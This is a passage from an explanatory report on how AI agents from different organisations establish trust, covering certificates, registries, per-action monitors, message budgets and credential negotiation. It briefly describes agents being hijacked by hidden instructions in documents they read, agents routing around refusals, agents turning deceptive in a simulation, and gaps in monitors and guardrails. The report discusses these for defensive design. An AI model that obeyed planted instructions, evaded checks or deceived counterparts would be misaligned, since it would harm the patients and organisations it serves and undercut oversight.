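Browser makers have since become willing to expel a CA before a disaster happens. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing a pattern of compliance failures. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, which gave customers time to move. Entrust sold its public certificate business within months. This discipline is effective, but it gives the private company that makes the most popular browser a lot of power over who may act as an authority.

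Liability is the weakest part of the system. The CA/Browser Forum's rules for Extended Validation, its most thorough level of checking, let a CA cap its liability at $2,000 per certificate for each party that relied on it. A hospital that sent thousands of records to an impostor would recover little.

### European open banking

The EU's 2015 payments directive, PSD2, gave public authorities a much larger role. It lets licensed companies read a customer's bank account or start payments from it if the customer agrees. If the patient uses one of these companies to pay her share of the knee operation, each party has to prove something different.

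| Party | What it proves | To whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | That it is fit to hold a licence | Its national financial authority | Accounts, security plans, details of managers, insurance or a similar guarantee |
| Payment provider | Its identity, its licence and the services the licence covers | The bank | A certificate from an issuer under state supervision |
| Bank | That it controls the address the provider has contacted | The payment provider | An ordinary TLS certificate |
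| Customer | Her identity and her approval of the payment | The bank | Two-factor authentication |

The provider's certificate contains its licence number, the name of the authority that granted the licence, and the roles it may perform. A company licensed only to read accounts therefore can't use its certificate to start a payment. European rules require the provider to identify itself to the bank with one of these certificates, but the provider has to look in a public register to confirm the bank's own licence.

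A financial authority can withdraw a provider's licence and ask the issuer to revoke its certificate. The certificate may look valid until it is revoked, so a careful bank also checks the register. If a customer reports a payment she never approved, the bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day. The bank can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault, and compulsory insurance makes it more likely that the provider can pay.

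PSD2 also prevents the bank from requiring a licensed provider to sign a contract before connecting. The bank may refuse access only for documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must report the refusal to the authority. Banks compete with some of these providers, so without these rules they could use security as an excuse to keep rivals out.

A similar arrangement would suit the hospital and the insurer, with a health authority licensing the hospital and an insurance authority licensing the insurer. It would take a long time to build. The EU adopted PSD2 in 2015, but its technical rules on identification didn't apply until September 2019, and they cover only one industry in one region.

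### Registries and signatures for agents

Agents need a reliable way to identify themselves before any authority can keep a list of them. Many bots name themselves in a user-agent string, a line of text that any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a set of draft standards at the IETF, replaces this with a signature. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its own website. With each request, the agent sends the location of those keys and a signature covering the name of the site it is contacting, the current time and an expiry time. The site fetches the keys and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the site's name, a dishonest site can't reuse it to impersonate the agent at another site.

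A valid signature shows which operator is responsible for a request, but not whether that operator is honest. Fraudsters can publish keys too, so somebody still has to decide which operators to accept. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and helped write the drafts, keeps a list of verified bots and agents that its customers can use. Cloudflare thus becomes the authority for sites that don't want to judge each agent themselves.

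Card networks are setting up registries of their own. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, using the same kind of signature. Visa vets agents and puts the public keys of approved ones in a directory. A merchant that receives a signed request looks up the key and can tell whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also registers agents. It gives an approved agent a token in place of the customer's card number, and the token works only for that agent and only as the customer has permitted. Mastercard can cancel the token without replacing the card. AP2 and Verifiable Intent record what the customer agreed to buy, and the card networks decide which agents may present that agreement to a merchant.

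Card networks are well placed to do this because they already have contracts with the banks on both sides of a purchase. They can expel members, impose penalties and decide who bears the loss in a dispute, which no web standard can do. But they only handle payments, so they couldn't help the hospital's agent ask a question about coverage. They also have a commercial interest in whom they admit. For example, an agent that steers shoppers towards cheaper bank transfers would threaten their revenue.

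Governments could decide who may connect, or set the rules for whoever decides. China has a national standard on agent interconnection, and a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, met in Paris from 30 November 2026 to work on agents. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) also lists the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology among the bodies developing standards for agents. To admit or expel anyone, a state has to back a standard with a registry and penalties. China can do this within its own borders, but the ITU can't do it anywhere, because its recommendations bind companies only where a government makes them law. Its focus groups only prepare material for the committees that draft those recommendations.

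The history Bucknall and colleagues trace gives some reason to doubt that an official standard will win. In the 1980s, the International Organization for Standardization and the committee that is now the ITU's standards arm developed a rival to the internet's protocols, with support from the European Community and companies such as IBM. Their committees had to reconcile so many interests that the standard became too complex to implement reliably. By the early 1990s, many of its designers were coordinating their work by email over the internet protocols they hoped to replace. One part that survived is X.509, the certificate format websites still use.

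The same history also supports the authority view, because security came late to the early internet and was expensive to add. Bucknall and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which a secure protocol benefits each user little until everyone else adopts it. A regulator or a card network can solve this problem by making the protocol compulsory. There may not be much time, since the number of potential MCP servers passed 70,000 about 15 months after launch, and the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

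Their main worry about governance, however, is that a few people and companies already control the agent protocols. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, but it had co-founded that body with OpenAI, Google and others. If the same companies ran the registry of approved agents, they would decide whether to admit their competitors. The comparison by Bucknall and colleagues leaves out geopolitics, which would matter a great deal to any registry that both American and Chinese companies had to join.

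### Federations and public reputation

Some designers want the benefits of a registry without a single owner. In a federation, several authorities each admit their own members and recognise one another's decisions. A hospital in Portugal could join through a Portuguese health body and an insurer in Germany through a German financial one. Each agent would present a chain of signed statements leading to an authority that the other side accepts. Open banking already works much like this, because a licence from one country's authority can be used throughout the European Economic Area. A federation avoids giving one body a monopoly, but a careless member can admit a fraudster to the whole network, which is the weakness that DigiNotar exposed.

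ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, lets anyone register an agent. It defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to its description, the reputation registry stores ratings from the agent's clients, and the validation registry stores the results of independent checks, which could include remote attestation. No administrator can refuse an applicant or quietly delete a bad review.

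The trouble is that fake identities are cheap. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many identities and uses them to vouch for one another. Suppose $n$ real clients give an agent an average score of $s$ out of 100, and its owner adds $k$ perfect scores from invented clients. The average becomes

$$\bar{s} = \frac{ns + 100k}{n+k}$$

If 20 real clients give an average of 30, the owner needs 120 fake ratings to raise the average to 90. At ten cents for each address and rating, that costs $12. An agent with a terrible record can also abandon its identity and register again as a newcomer.

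The standard's designers acknowledge the problem. Anyone who requests a summary score has to specify whose ratings to count, so the hospital could count only those from hospitals it knows. This works if the hospital has a reliable list of real hospitals, which a registry provides. John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued more generally in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the resources and coordination of everyone involved.

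Another remedy is to require each agent to put down a deposit, which it loses for misconduct. This makes fake identities more expensive, but somebody has to rule on what counts as misconduct. Ruan (2026) similarly argues in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that agents will learn to game reputation unless institutions enforce rules. He cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises. His paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and his solution runs on a blockchain with its own token, developed by the foundation he works for, though his argument about institutions doesn't depend on the token.

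### United Airlines and the decision to exclude

In the United States, no outside authority licenses AI shopping or travel agents, so each website decides for itself. United Airlines' terms of 11 November 2026 require written permission before any AI agent searches, books or buys on its website or app, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. The terms' definition of an agent includes browser features, and the rule applies even if a person supervises the agent and approves each step. Ordinary browsers, assistive technology and search engines that index public pages are exempt. United hasn't yet approved any outside agent.

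The airline changed its passenger contract on the same day. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that United may now cancel a booking without notice if an agent made or changed it, although it will honour bookings made before 11 November. The policy extends to travel agencies and booking sites. Search Engine Journal found that three days after the change, United's robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors, named no AI agents. An agent that looked for the rule there would have missed it, and the traveller could have had their booking cancelled.

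Other airlines have chosen differently. Travel Noire notes that Delta and American make allowances for AI-assisted transactions, each under its own policy. Southwest lets ChatGPT users search and compare its flights, then sends them to its own website to pay. A travel agent program that is welcome at one airline may therefore cause its user to lose a ticket at another. A shared credential would not prevent this, because United could refuse the program even if Visa had approved it.

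United cites security and regulation as its reasons. It warns that travellers who share passwords with an assistant may expose private information or end up with purchases they didn't intend. Passengers also have to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no explosives or other banned items, and United doubts that software can do this for them. These risks are real, and Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* mentions a case in which Muse, Meta's personal agent, leaked a user's address online.

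But the ban is much broader than these reasons require. A limited OAuth token would let an agent book a flight without seeing the traveller's password, and United could require a human at check-in while letting agents compare fares. Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, gave a commercial reason when he said he didn't want "another middleman". Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money and that United wants to avoid a surge of bot searches (*United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, has said airlines worry that AI intermediaries will eventually ask to be paid (*One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*, Islands).

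### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has tested whether a website can use the law to keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and shop for them. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon alleged the assistant broke both rules and that Amazon couldn't tell its activity from a human's. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts.

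The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depends on the route the data takes. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the site. The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon with Perplexity's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity. It also found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing on the evidence so far.

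The court said that a more autonomous agent, or one whose company contacts a website directly from its own servers, might be treated differently. It also left open claims based on contracts and other laws. In September it refused Amazon's request to revisit the ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's warning in its August opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

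Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its system works. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that the agent can use passwords in secure storage without seeing them.

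*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. None of these rulings establishes a general right for agents to enter websites, or for websites to exclude them.

### Security against choice

Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is reasonable for a business that has to handle complaints when an order goes wrong. If an agent hides its identity, Amazon can't contact its operator, limit a faulty version or tell a thief from a customer's assistant. Signed identification would solve this part of the dispute.

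It would also make agents easier to block. A website can use a single rule to block agents that sign their requests honestly, while an agent that imitates a human may get through. As long as websites are free to refuse every agent, operators have a reason to avoid the identification that security depends on.

Perplexity argues that customers should be able to choose their own assistant. It accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the ads (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it is judging the safety of a competitor. Some of its objections are about sales, including the complaint that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. Shoppers have alternatives, since Walmart has partnered with Meta on Muse, but that is little help to someone whose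 order history and subscriptions are at Amazon.

The dangers and benefits are still mostly predictions. According to Engadget, agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides out of the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween 2026. United has detected relatively few bookings by agents.

Open banking suggests a better compromise than letting every website make its own rule. An independent body could license agents, require insurance and publish a register, and websites would then have to admit licensed agents unless they could document a specific risk. Developers would have a reason to make their agents identify themselves, and websites' commercial interests would have less influence on which agents are admitted. But the case for forcing access is weaker for shops than for banks, because a bank holds the customer's own money while a shop is selling its own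 goods. Licensing would also favour large companies. Meta could afford the lawyers, audits and insurance, while a small developer with a safer agent might never apply.

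## The view that every action must be checked, whatever was proved before contact

A licence, a certificate and an attestation report describe a system as it was when somebody examined it. An AI agent's later actions also depend on what it reads after that examination, such as a referral letter with a hidden instruction to send other patients' records.

Otsuka and colleagues call this kind of hijacking puppeteering. The agent's credentials remain valid throughout. Agents are more exposed than people at a keyboard because an agent's task can run for hours or days across several services without anyone authenticating again.

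People who hold the action view therefore want each system to check everything its counterpart attempts, at the point where it would take effect. An insurer that does this doesn't have to work out whether the hospital's agent is honest, hijacked or mistaken, because it refuses a forbidden request in all three cases.

### Four things called intent

Designers often propose to verify an agent's "intent", but they use the word for four different things. Here is each of the four in the case of the patient who needs the knee operation.

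| Sense of "intent" | The patient's case | Can a signature bind it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | To find out whether her policy covers the operation, without the insurer learning anything else about her health | No |
| What the user signed | Permission to check coverage and request pre-approval until Friday at 18:00 | Yes |
| What the agent declares | "I am asking about one procedure code" | Yes, as a statement the agent made |
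| What the agent will do | Ask about that code, or ask for her whole file | No |

A signature ties a text to a key. It can prove that the patient approved certain words and that the agent made a certain declaration, and neither can be altered later without detection. But it can't guarantee that the words captured what the patient wanted or that the agent's declaration is true. A hijacked agent can sign a harmless declaration and then send a different request.

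A checker can compare the declaration with the signed permission, then compare the action the agent attempts with both. If all three agree, the action is within the written limits, though the patient might still object to it. Otsuka and colleagues call this remaining problem the semantic intent gap, and they leave open whether cryptography can ever prove intent. The action view requires only that the checker recognise a forbidden action when an agent attempts one, which is less than proving intent.

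### What Rice's theorem rules out

It would be better still to prove, before a program runs, that it will never misbehave, but Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no method can do this for every program. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem applies to programming languages that can express any computation, as the common ones can.

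The reason is easiest to see with an example. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that can always tell whether a program will ever send patient records to an outsider. Take any program $M$ and input $w$, and write a new program $P$ that first runs $M$ on $w$ in private and then sends the records out. $P$ reaches its second step only if $M$ finishes, so

$$P \text{ is safe} \iff M \text{ never halts on } w$$

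The checker could then determine whether any program will ever halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the more concrete case of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. It passed all the test runs, which went up to a million steps.

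The theorem doesn't prevent a checker from being right about particular programs, or about nearly all the programs it checks. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, stress that their impossibility results set no minimum on a guardrail's average error rate. A checker can also avoid ever approving a harmful program by rejecting everything it can't verify, but it will then reject many harmless ones too.

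The theorem also does not apply when the programs can do only a few simple things. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes a choice between restricting what programs can express and accepting that some questions about them have no general answer. If the insurer accepts only a form with fields for a patient, a procedure code and a date, it can check every possible form.

For two organisations, a more ordinary obstacle usually comes first, because the insurer won't let the hospital read the claims agent's code at all.

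### Why restricting actions avoids the problem

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) correctly gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no analysis of arbitrary programs can always decide. But a payment system can enforce the limit without predicting what the agent will do. It adds up the refunds so far and declines the next one if it would push the total over the limit.

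Amer and colleagues make this difference precise. A guard, in their terms, judges an output before anyone uses it, while a monitor watches a running program and can stop each action before it happens. Let $s$ be the sequence of actions so far, $a$ the action the program is about to take, and $\text{Bad}$ the set of forbidden sequences. The monitor follows the rule

$$\text{allow } a \iff sa \notin \text{Bad}$$

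They prove that a monitor can apply this rule without error if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences belong to $\text{Bad}$. For a ban on named actions, the algorithm only has to look for those names in the sequence, however complicated the program is.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor observes every action and can stop each one in time. A log that records a disclosure a second after it happens cannot prevent it, so it does not protect the patient.

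Some rules also can't be enforced by watching what a program does. One example is a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer, because however long a customer has waited, the answer might still come. The insurer can replace this rule with a deadline that can be checked, such as one hour. A rule that an answer must not depend on a secret is harder to enforce, because checking it requires comparing what the program did with what it would have done if the secret had been different. If the hospital doesn't want a patient's psychiatric history to affect a coverage decision, it is safest to withhold the history from the claims agent.

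### A budget of five messages

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits whom an agent may contact, how often, for how long and with how many messages. The system relies on a central registry called the Provider.

1. Each organisation registers its agent with the Provider and states a contact policy. The hospital might allow its agent to open 20 sessions with the insurer, and the insurer might accept 10 from the hospital.
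2. The hospital's agent asks the Provider for permission to contact the claims agent. The Provider checks that both policies allow it and starts a counter at the lower figure, 10. It returns a signed authorisation with the claims agent's address and keys, and lowers the counter by one.
3. In the handshake phase, the hospital's agent presents the authorisation and its limits on messages and time. The claims agent verifies them and replies with its own limits. The two also derive a key for the session.
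4. In the transmission phase, they exchange requests and answers. Each message carries a token, and the receiver checks the token, the remaining count and the clock. The session ends when the task is finished or either side's budget runs out.

The tokens come from a hash chain. Suppose the hospital gives its agent a budget of five messages. The agent starts with a seed $s_0$ and applies a hash function $H$ five times:

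$$s_1 = H(s_0),\quad s_2 = H(s_1),\quad \ldots,\quad s_5 = H(s_4)$$

Software acting for the hospital signs the last value, $s_5$, together with the number 5. The agent then uses the earlier values as tokens, revealing them in reverse order. Anyone can calculate $s_5$ from $s_4$, but nobody can feasibly work back from $s_5$ to $s_4$, so each token is easy to check and hard to guess.

| Message | Token revealed | The insurer's check | Messages left |
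|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | $s_4$ | $H(s_4) = s_5$ | 4 |
| Question 1 | $s_3$ | $H(s_3) = s_4$ | 3 |
| Question 2 | $s_2$ | $H(s_2) = s_3$ | 2 |
| Question 3 | $s_1$ | $H(s_1) = s_2$ | 1 |
| Question 4 | $s_0$ | $H(s_0) = s_1$ | 0 |

The opening handshake message uses up a token, so a budget of five allows four questions. The agent could secretly build a longer chain, but the hospital's signature covers the number 5, and the insurer stops at that limit. In the full design, each hash also includes the message number, the session and the counterpart's identity, which prevents the agent from using the same chain with a different insurer.

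The claims agent has its own chain for its replies, so each side counts the other's messages. If the hospital allows five messages and the insurer eight, the session's limit is five. This limit holds as long as at least one agent is honest. The time limit is weaker, because if one agent is corrupt, only the honest agent's clock enforces it. If both are corrupt, they can ignore every budget, and Avizheh and colleagues offer no guarantee.

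Their security proof also assumes that an attacker corrupts agents before communication begins, while the main argument for checking every action is about agents corrupted partway through. The insurer would count a hijacked agent's messages in the same way, so the budget should still hold, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

A larger limitation is that MAGIQ counts messages but does not check their content. Each message includes a field for the sender's intent, but the hash chain does not verify that the field is accurate. The hospital agent could use one of its four questions to request the records of a thousand patients, so the insurer would still need its own rules about what the agent may request in each question.

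### Holding a request back until the last moment

Das, an independent inventor, focuses on the individual action in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)* (2026). The paper responds to a dispute over the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to give rivals access to the phone features its own services use. In June 2026, Apple announced that its new Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, arguing that equivalent access for other companies' assistants would be unsafe. Das proposes letting any assistant request an action while the phone keeps the power to carry it out.

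The draft's main example is an assistant that wants to send a tax return to Alice.

1. The assistant submits a request, which has no effect by itself.
2. The phone turns the request into an exact description: this file, identified by its fingerprint, to this address, through this app, within 30 seconds. It adds a fresh nonce.
3. Protected hardware checks who is asking, what for, whether the nonce is fresh, and whether the user has revoked permission.
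4. The user confirms this particular act, perhaps with a face scan. Having unlocked the phone that morning isn't enough.
5. The hardware signs a receipt of what it checked. If it can't complete a check, for instance because it can't find out about revocation, the request fails.
6. It issues a permission that works only for this act and this assistant, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere.
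7. The component that actually sends messages, which Das calls the finality sink, compares the permission with what it is about to send.
8. Once the message has gone, the phone marks the nonce as used, so nobody can repeat the act.

The seventh step protects against a change between approval and execution. For example, malicious software might substitute another address after the hardware approves a message to Alice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one a system carries out.

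The same sequence could protect the hospital and the insurer, but each would need its own final check. The hospital would place its check where data leaves its network, and the insurer where a promise of payment becomes binding. In Das's draft, only the phone does the checking, and the assistant has to accept the result. Apple would still write the policy, so it could still refuse a competitor for commercial reasons.

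The proposal is new and largely untested. Das submitted the first version on 19 August 2026 under the title *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security*. Version 03, dated 5 September, expires on 9 March 2027. It is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted. Das has published software that rejects replayed, altered, revoked and stolen permissions, but it runs in a virtual environment. Das describes the draft's speed figures as illustrative estimates, except those identified as measurements.

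### Revocation during a session

Permission can also end while a session is open. Suppose the hospital discovers at 10:00 that an intruder controls its scheduling agent. If the insurer relies on an access token that expires at 11:00, the intruder can keep using it for another hour. Under MAGIQ with a budget of five, the intruder can ask at most four more questions in the current session, and then needs the Provider's permission to open another. Under Das's design, the next request fails if news of the revocation has arrived.

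The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, is designed to deliver that news. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, an identity provider sends an event to every subscribed service as soon as it revokes a token or detects suspicious activity or a credential change. The services don't have to wait for the token to expire or keep checking whether it is still valid. For two-sided use, the hospital and the insurer would each have to subscribe to the other's events.

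Both organisations must also decide what to do when a check can't be completed. If the insurer refuses every request while the hospital's identity service is offline, a technical fault could block bookings for operations. If the insurer keeps accepting requests, an intruder has a reason to take the service offline first. A sensible compromise might let the agents continue with general questions about coverage and suspend anything that reveals a diagnosis or commits money.

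Smaller message budgets require more frequent checks. In MAGIQ, an agent that makes $m$ requests with at most $Q$ per session needs $\lceil m/Q \rceil$ authorisations. Avizheh and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.176 seconds per authorisation, with the two agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider on the US west coast. At that rate, a hundred requests would take about 1.8 seconds longer in sessions of ten and 3.5 seconds longer in sessions of five. Each new session repeats the checks on identity and permission but not on software. If the insurer had replaced its model over the weekend, the hospital would notice only if it also asked for fresh attestation.

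### Delay, fatigue and harmful combinations

Automatic checks take little time compared with running a language model, and a hospital could easily handle the added time and data. In the same tests, current models took between 7 and 30 seconds on each task, so MAGIQ's overhead was between 0.6% and 2.4% of that time. Checking and sending a token took 0.03 milliseconds on each side. Opening a session used about 89 kilobytes of data, 42 times as much as an earlier system, mostly because MAGIQ uses large signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

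Human approval is the most demanding part of checking every action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. Some reports had both problems. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. A clerk who had to confirm every coverage question would probably do the same, and the signed confirmation in Das's fourth step would then show only that somebody had pressed a button.

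The alternatives have problems too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only way to avoid constant prompts in commercial agents is often to let another language model decide, and users may have little control over that model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such models missed some attempts to exceed an agent's permissions. A sandbox, which confines an agent to a limited environment and lets it act freely inside, works better for routine tasks. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts in its coding agent by 84%. But a sandbox depends on somebody setting its boundary correctly, and a request to another organisation has to cross that boundary anyway.

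Harmful combinations of actions are a more basic difficulty. Suppose the insurer lets the hospital's agent ask whether a named person's policy covers a given treatment. One question about a knee operation is harmless, but forty questions about the same person, on dialysis, HIV drugs, fertility treatment and other care, could reveal a good deal about the cover she chose and why. Each question passes the check because it is harmful only in combination with the others.

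A monitor that records past actions can catch this if someone has written the rule. Amer and colleagues define their forbidden sets over whole sequences of actions, so a monitor can enforce "no more than three treatments per patient per month" as readily as a ban on a single action. But someone has to think of the combination first, and 20 permitted actions form 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples. Agents also make the task harder by looking for another route after a refusal. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* sometimes experienced this as overreach even when the agent respected every permission. If the agent puts half its questions to a second insurer, neither insurer's monitor records the full sequence.

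### Why a check before contact still matters

None of these mechanisms can retrieve data once it has been sent. A monitor that stops the twelfth suspicious request has already let the system answer eleven. Das makes a similar point about audit logs, which record a theft but can't undo it. If the hospital sends a diagnosis to an impostor, that one message does all the harm, and only a check before it was sent could have prevented it.

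Per-action checks also depend on the evidence that the other views call for. At its final check, the hospital must know who the recipient is to decide whether the diagnosis may be sent. MAGIQ and Das's draft both establish identity and authority first, so in practice they add per-action checks to a check before contact.

A monitor also works only inside the domain that runs it. The hospital can control what leaves its network, but only the insurer's systems can then stop the claims agent from passing the diagnosis on. To be sure the insurer has such a monitor, the hospital has to ask for evidence before it sends anything. Remote attestation could supply that evidence, since a monitor is ordinary code.

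Refusal is also least disruptive at the start. Turning away an unknown system during MAGIQ's handshake wastes a few milliseconds of computing, while ending the relationship a week later could mean cancelling an operation after the theatre and surgeon have been booked and the patient has arranged time off work. Early refusal also reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets. If the insurer's rules miss one harmful request in a thousand, an attacker who can make 5,000 requests should expect about five to succeed. An attacker who gets through a single handshake with a budget of five messages has four tries and about a 0.4% chance of success.

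## How much each side must reveal, and who goes first

A side that wants stronger proof must ask for more information, and that information may be sensitive. The patient's signed consent shows that she is about to have a knee operation. The claims agent's delegation shows how much it may promise without asking a human, which a hospital could exploit when billing. An organisation's rules can help a fraudster work out which requests will get through, and an agent's system prompt may contain trade secrets.

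Designers disagree about how much each side should reveal. *Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026), an individual IETF draft, has agents publish most of the evidence as signed statements of their abilities, authority and software, which any counterpart can fetch. A2A, by contrast, is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing how they work inside. Automated trust negotiation, an older line of research, falls between the two. Each side releases its sensitive credentials in stages, as the other shows that it qualifies to see them.

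### A separate policy for each credential

TLS makes a server show its certificate before the server has any information about the client. Winsborough, Seamons and Jones objected to this in *Automated Trust Negotiation* (2000), because the server can't protect a sensitive credential and a client that finds the certificate inadequate can't request another. Reversing the order would only move the problem to the client. If each side requires the other's credentials before showing any of its own, the exchange can't start.

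Their solution is to give each credential its own access policy, which states what the other side must show first. Software on each side holds the credentials and applies the policies, and the two sides take turns. Let $C_0, C_1, \ldots, C_m$ be the sets of credentials they send, with the hospital sending the even-numbered sets and the insurer the odd-numbered ones. Write $\text{gov}(c)$ for the access policy on credential $c$. Then

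$$c \in C_{i+1} \;\Rightarrow\; C_i \text{ satisfies } \text{gov}(c)$$

Each message may contain only credentials that the other side's last message has unlocked. The opening message, $C_0$, may contain only credentials that the hospital shows to anyone.

Policies can require a side to present a credential, but they can never require it to lack one. If the insurer demanded that the hospital have no malpractice finding, the hospital could satisfy the demand by withholding the finding.

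Suppose each side has three credentials.

| Holder | Credential | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $L$, its licence | Anyone |
| Hospital | $P$, the patient's signed consent | A party that has shown $I$ and $D$ |
| Hospital | $F$, its credit rating | A party that has shown $I$ |
| Insurer | $I$, its insurance licence | Anyone |
| Insurer | $D$, the claims agent's authority to give binding answers | A party that has shown $L$ |
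| Insurer | $R$, proof of its reinsurance | A party that has shown $L$ |

The insurer will answer a coverage question from anyone who shows $L$ and $P$.

### Eager and parsimonious negotiation

Under the eager strategy, each side sends everything the other has unlocked, whether or not it is relevant.

1. The hospital asks to open a coverage enquiry, without naming the patient, and attaches $L$.
2. The insurer sends $I$, $D$ and $R$.
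3. The hospital repeats its request and sends $L$, $P$ and $F$. The insurer now has what it needs and answers.

In the parsimonious strategy, the two sides begin by exchanging only requests for credentials. They work backwards from the goal until one side can meet a request with credentials it shows to anyone.

1. The hospital asks to open a coverage enquiry and sends no credentials.
2. The insurer asks for $L$ and $P$.
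3. The hospital can't release $P$ yet, so it asks for $I$ and $D$.
4. The insurer can't release $D$ yet, so it asks for $L$.
5. Anyone may see $L$, so the hospital knows that the negotiation can succeed. It sends $L$ and repeats its request for $I$ and $D$.
6. The insurer sends $I$ and $D$.
7. The hospital sends $L$ and $P$, and the insurer answers.

The owners of the credit rating and the reinsurance papers never disclose them. The difference is larger when a negotiation fails. Suppose the claims agent has no credential $D$. Under the eager strategy, the hospital sends $L$, the insurer replies with $I$ and $R$, and the hospital sends $F$ before discovering that nothing more can be unlocked. Under the parsimonious strategy, the insurer can't meet the request for $D$, and both sides stop.

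| | Eager | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|
| Messages before the insurer answers | 3 | 7 |
| Credentials revealed in a success | 6 | 4 |
| Credentials revealed if $D$ doesn't exist | 4 | 0 |
| What the requests reveal | Nothing, since there are none | That the hospital holds $P$, and, if $D$ exists, that the insurer holds it |

The last row shows the drawback of parsimony. When the hospital answers a request for the patient's consent by asking for $I$ and $D$, the insurer can infer that the consent exists. A dishonest insurer could collect such answers and then leave. Winsborough and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their guarantee of minimal disclosure assumes that both sides bargain in good faith.

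The reduction in credentials revealed also varies. In the paper's worked example, a manufacturer books shipping from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Both strategies reveal all seven credentials, and the parsimonious one takes eight stages instead of six. At each step it releases a smallest sufficient set, but the total may not be the smallest possible, because neither side can plan around the other's choices.

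Counting credentials also treats a hospital licence and a patient's consent as equally sensitive. In *Optimizing Cost-sensitive Trust-negotiation Protocols*, Chen, Clarke and colleagues (2004) instead give each credential and policy a sensitivity cost and look for the negotiation with the lowest total. If $P$, the one credential the insurer can't do without, has a sensitivity cost of 50 and everything else has 1, the total is 55 for the eager negotiation and 53 for the parsimonious one. The extra messages save very little because $P$ accounts for almost all of the total either way.

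### Circular dependency and completeness

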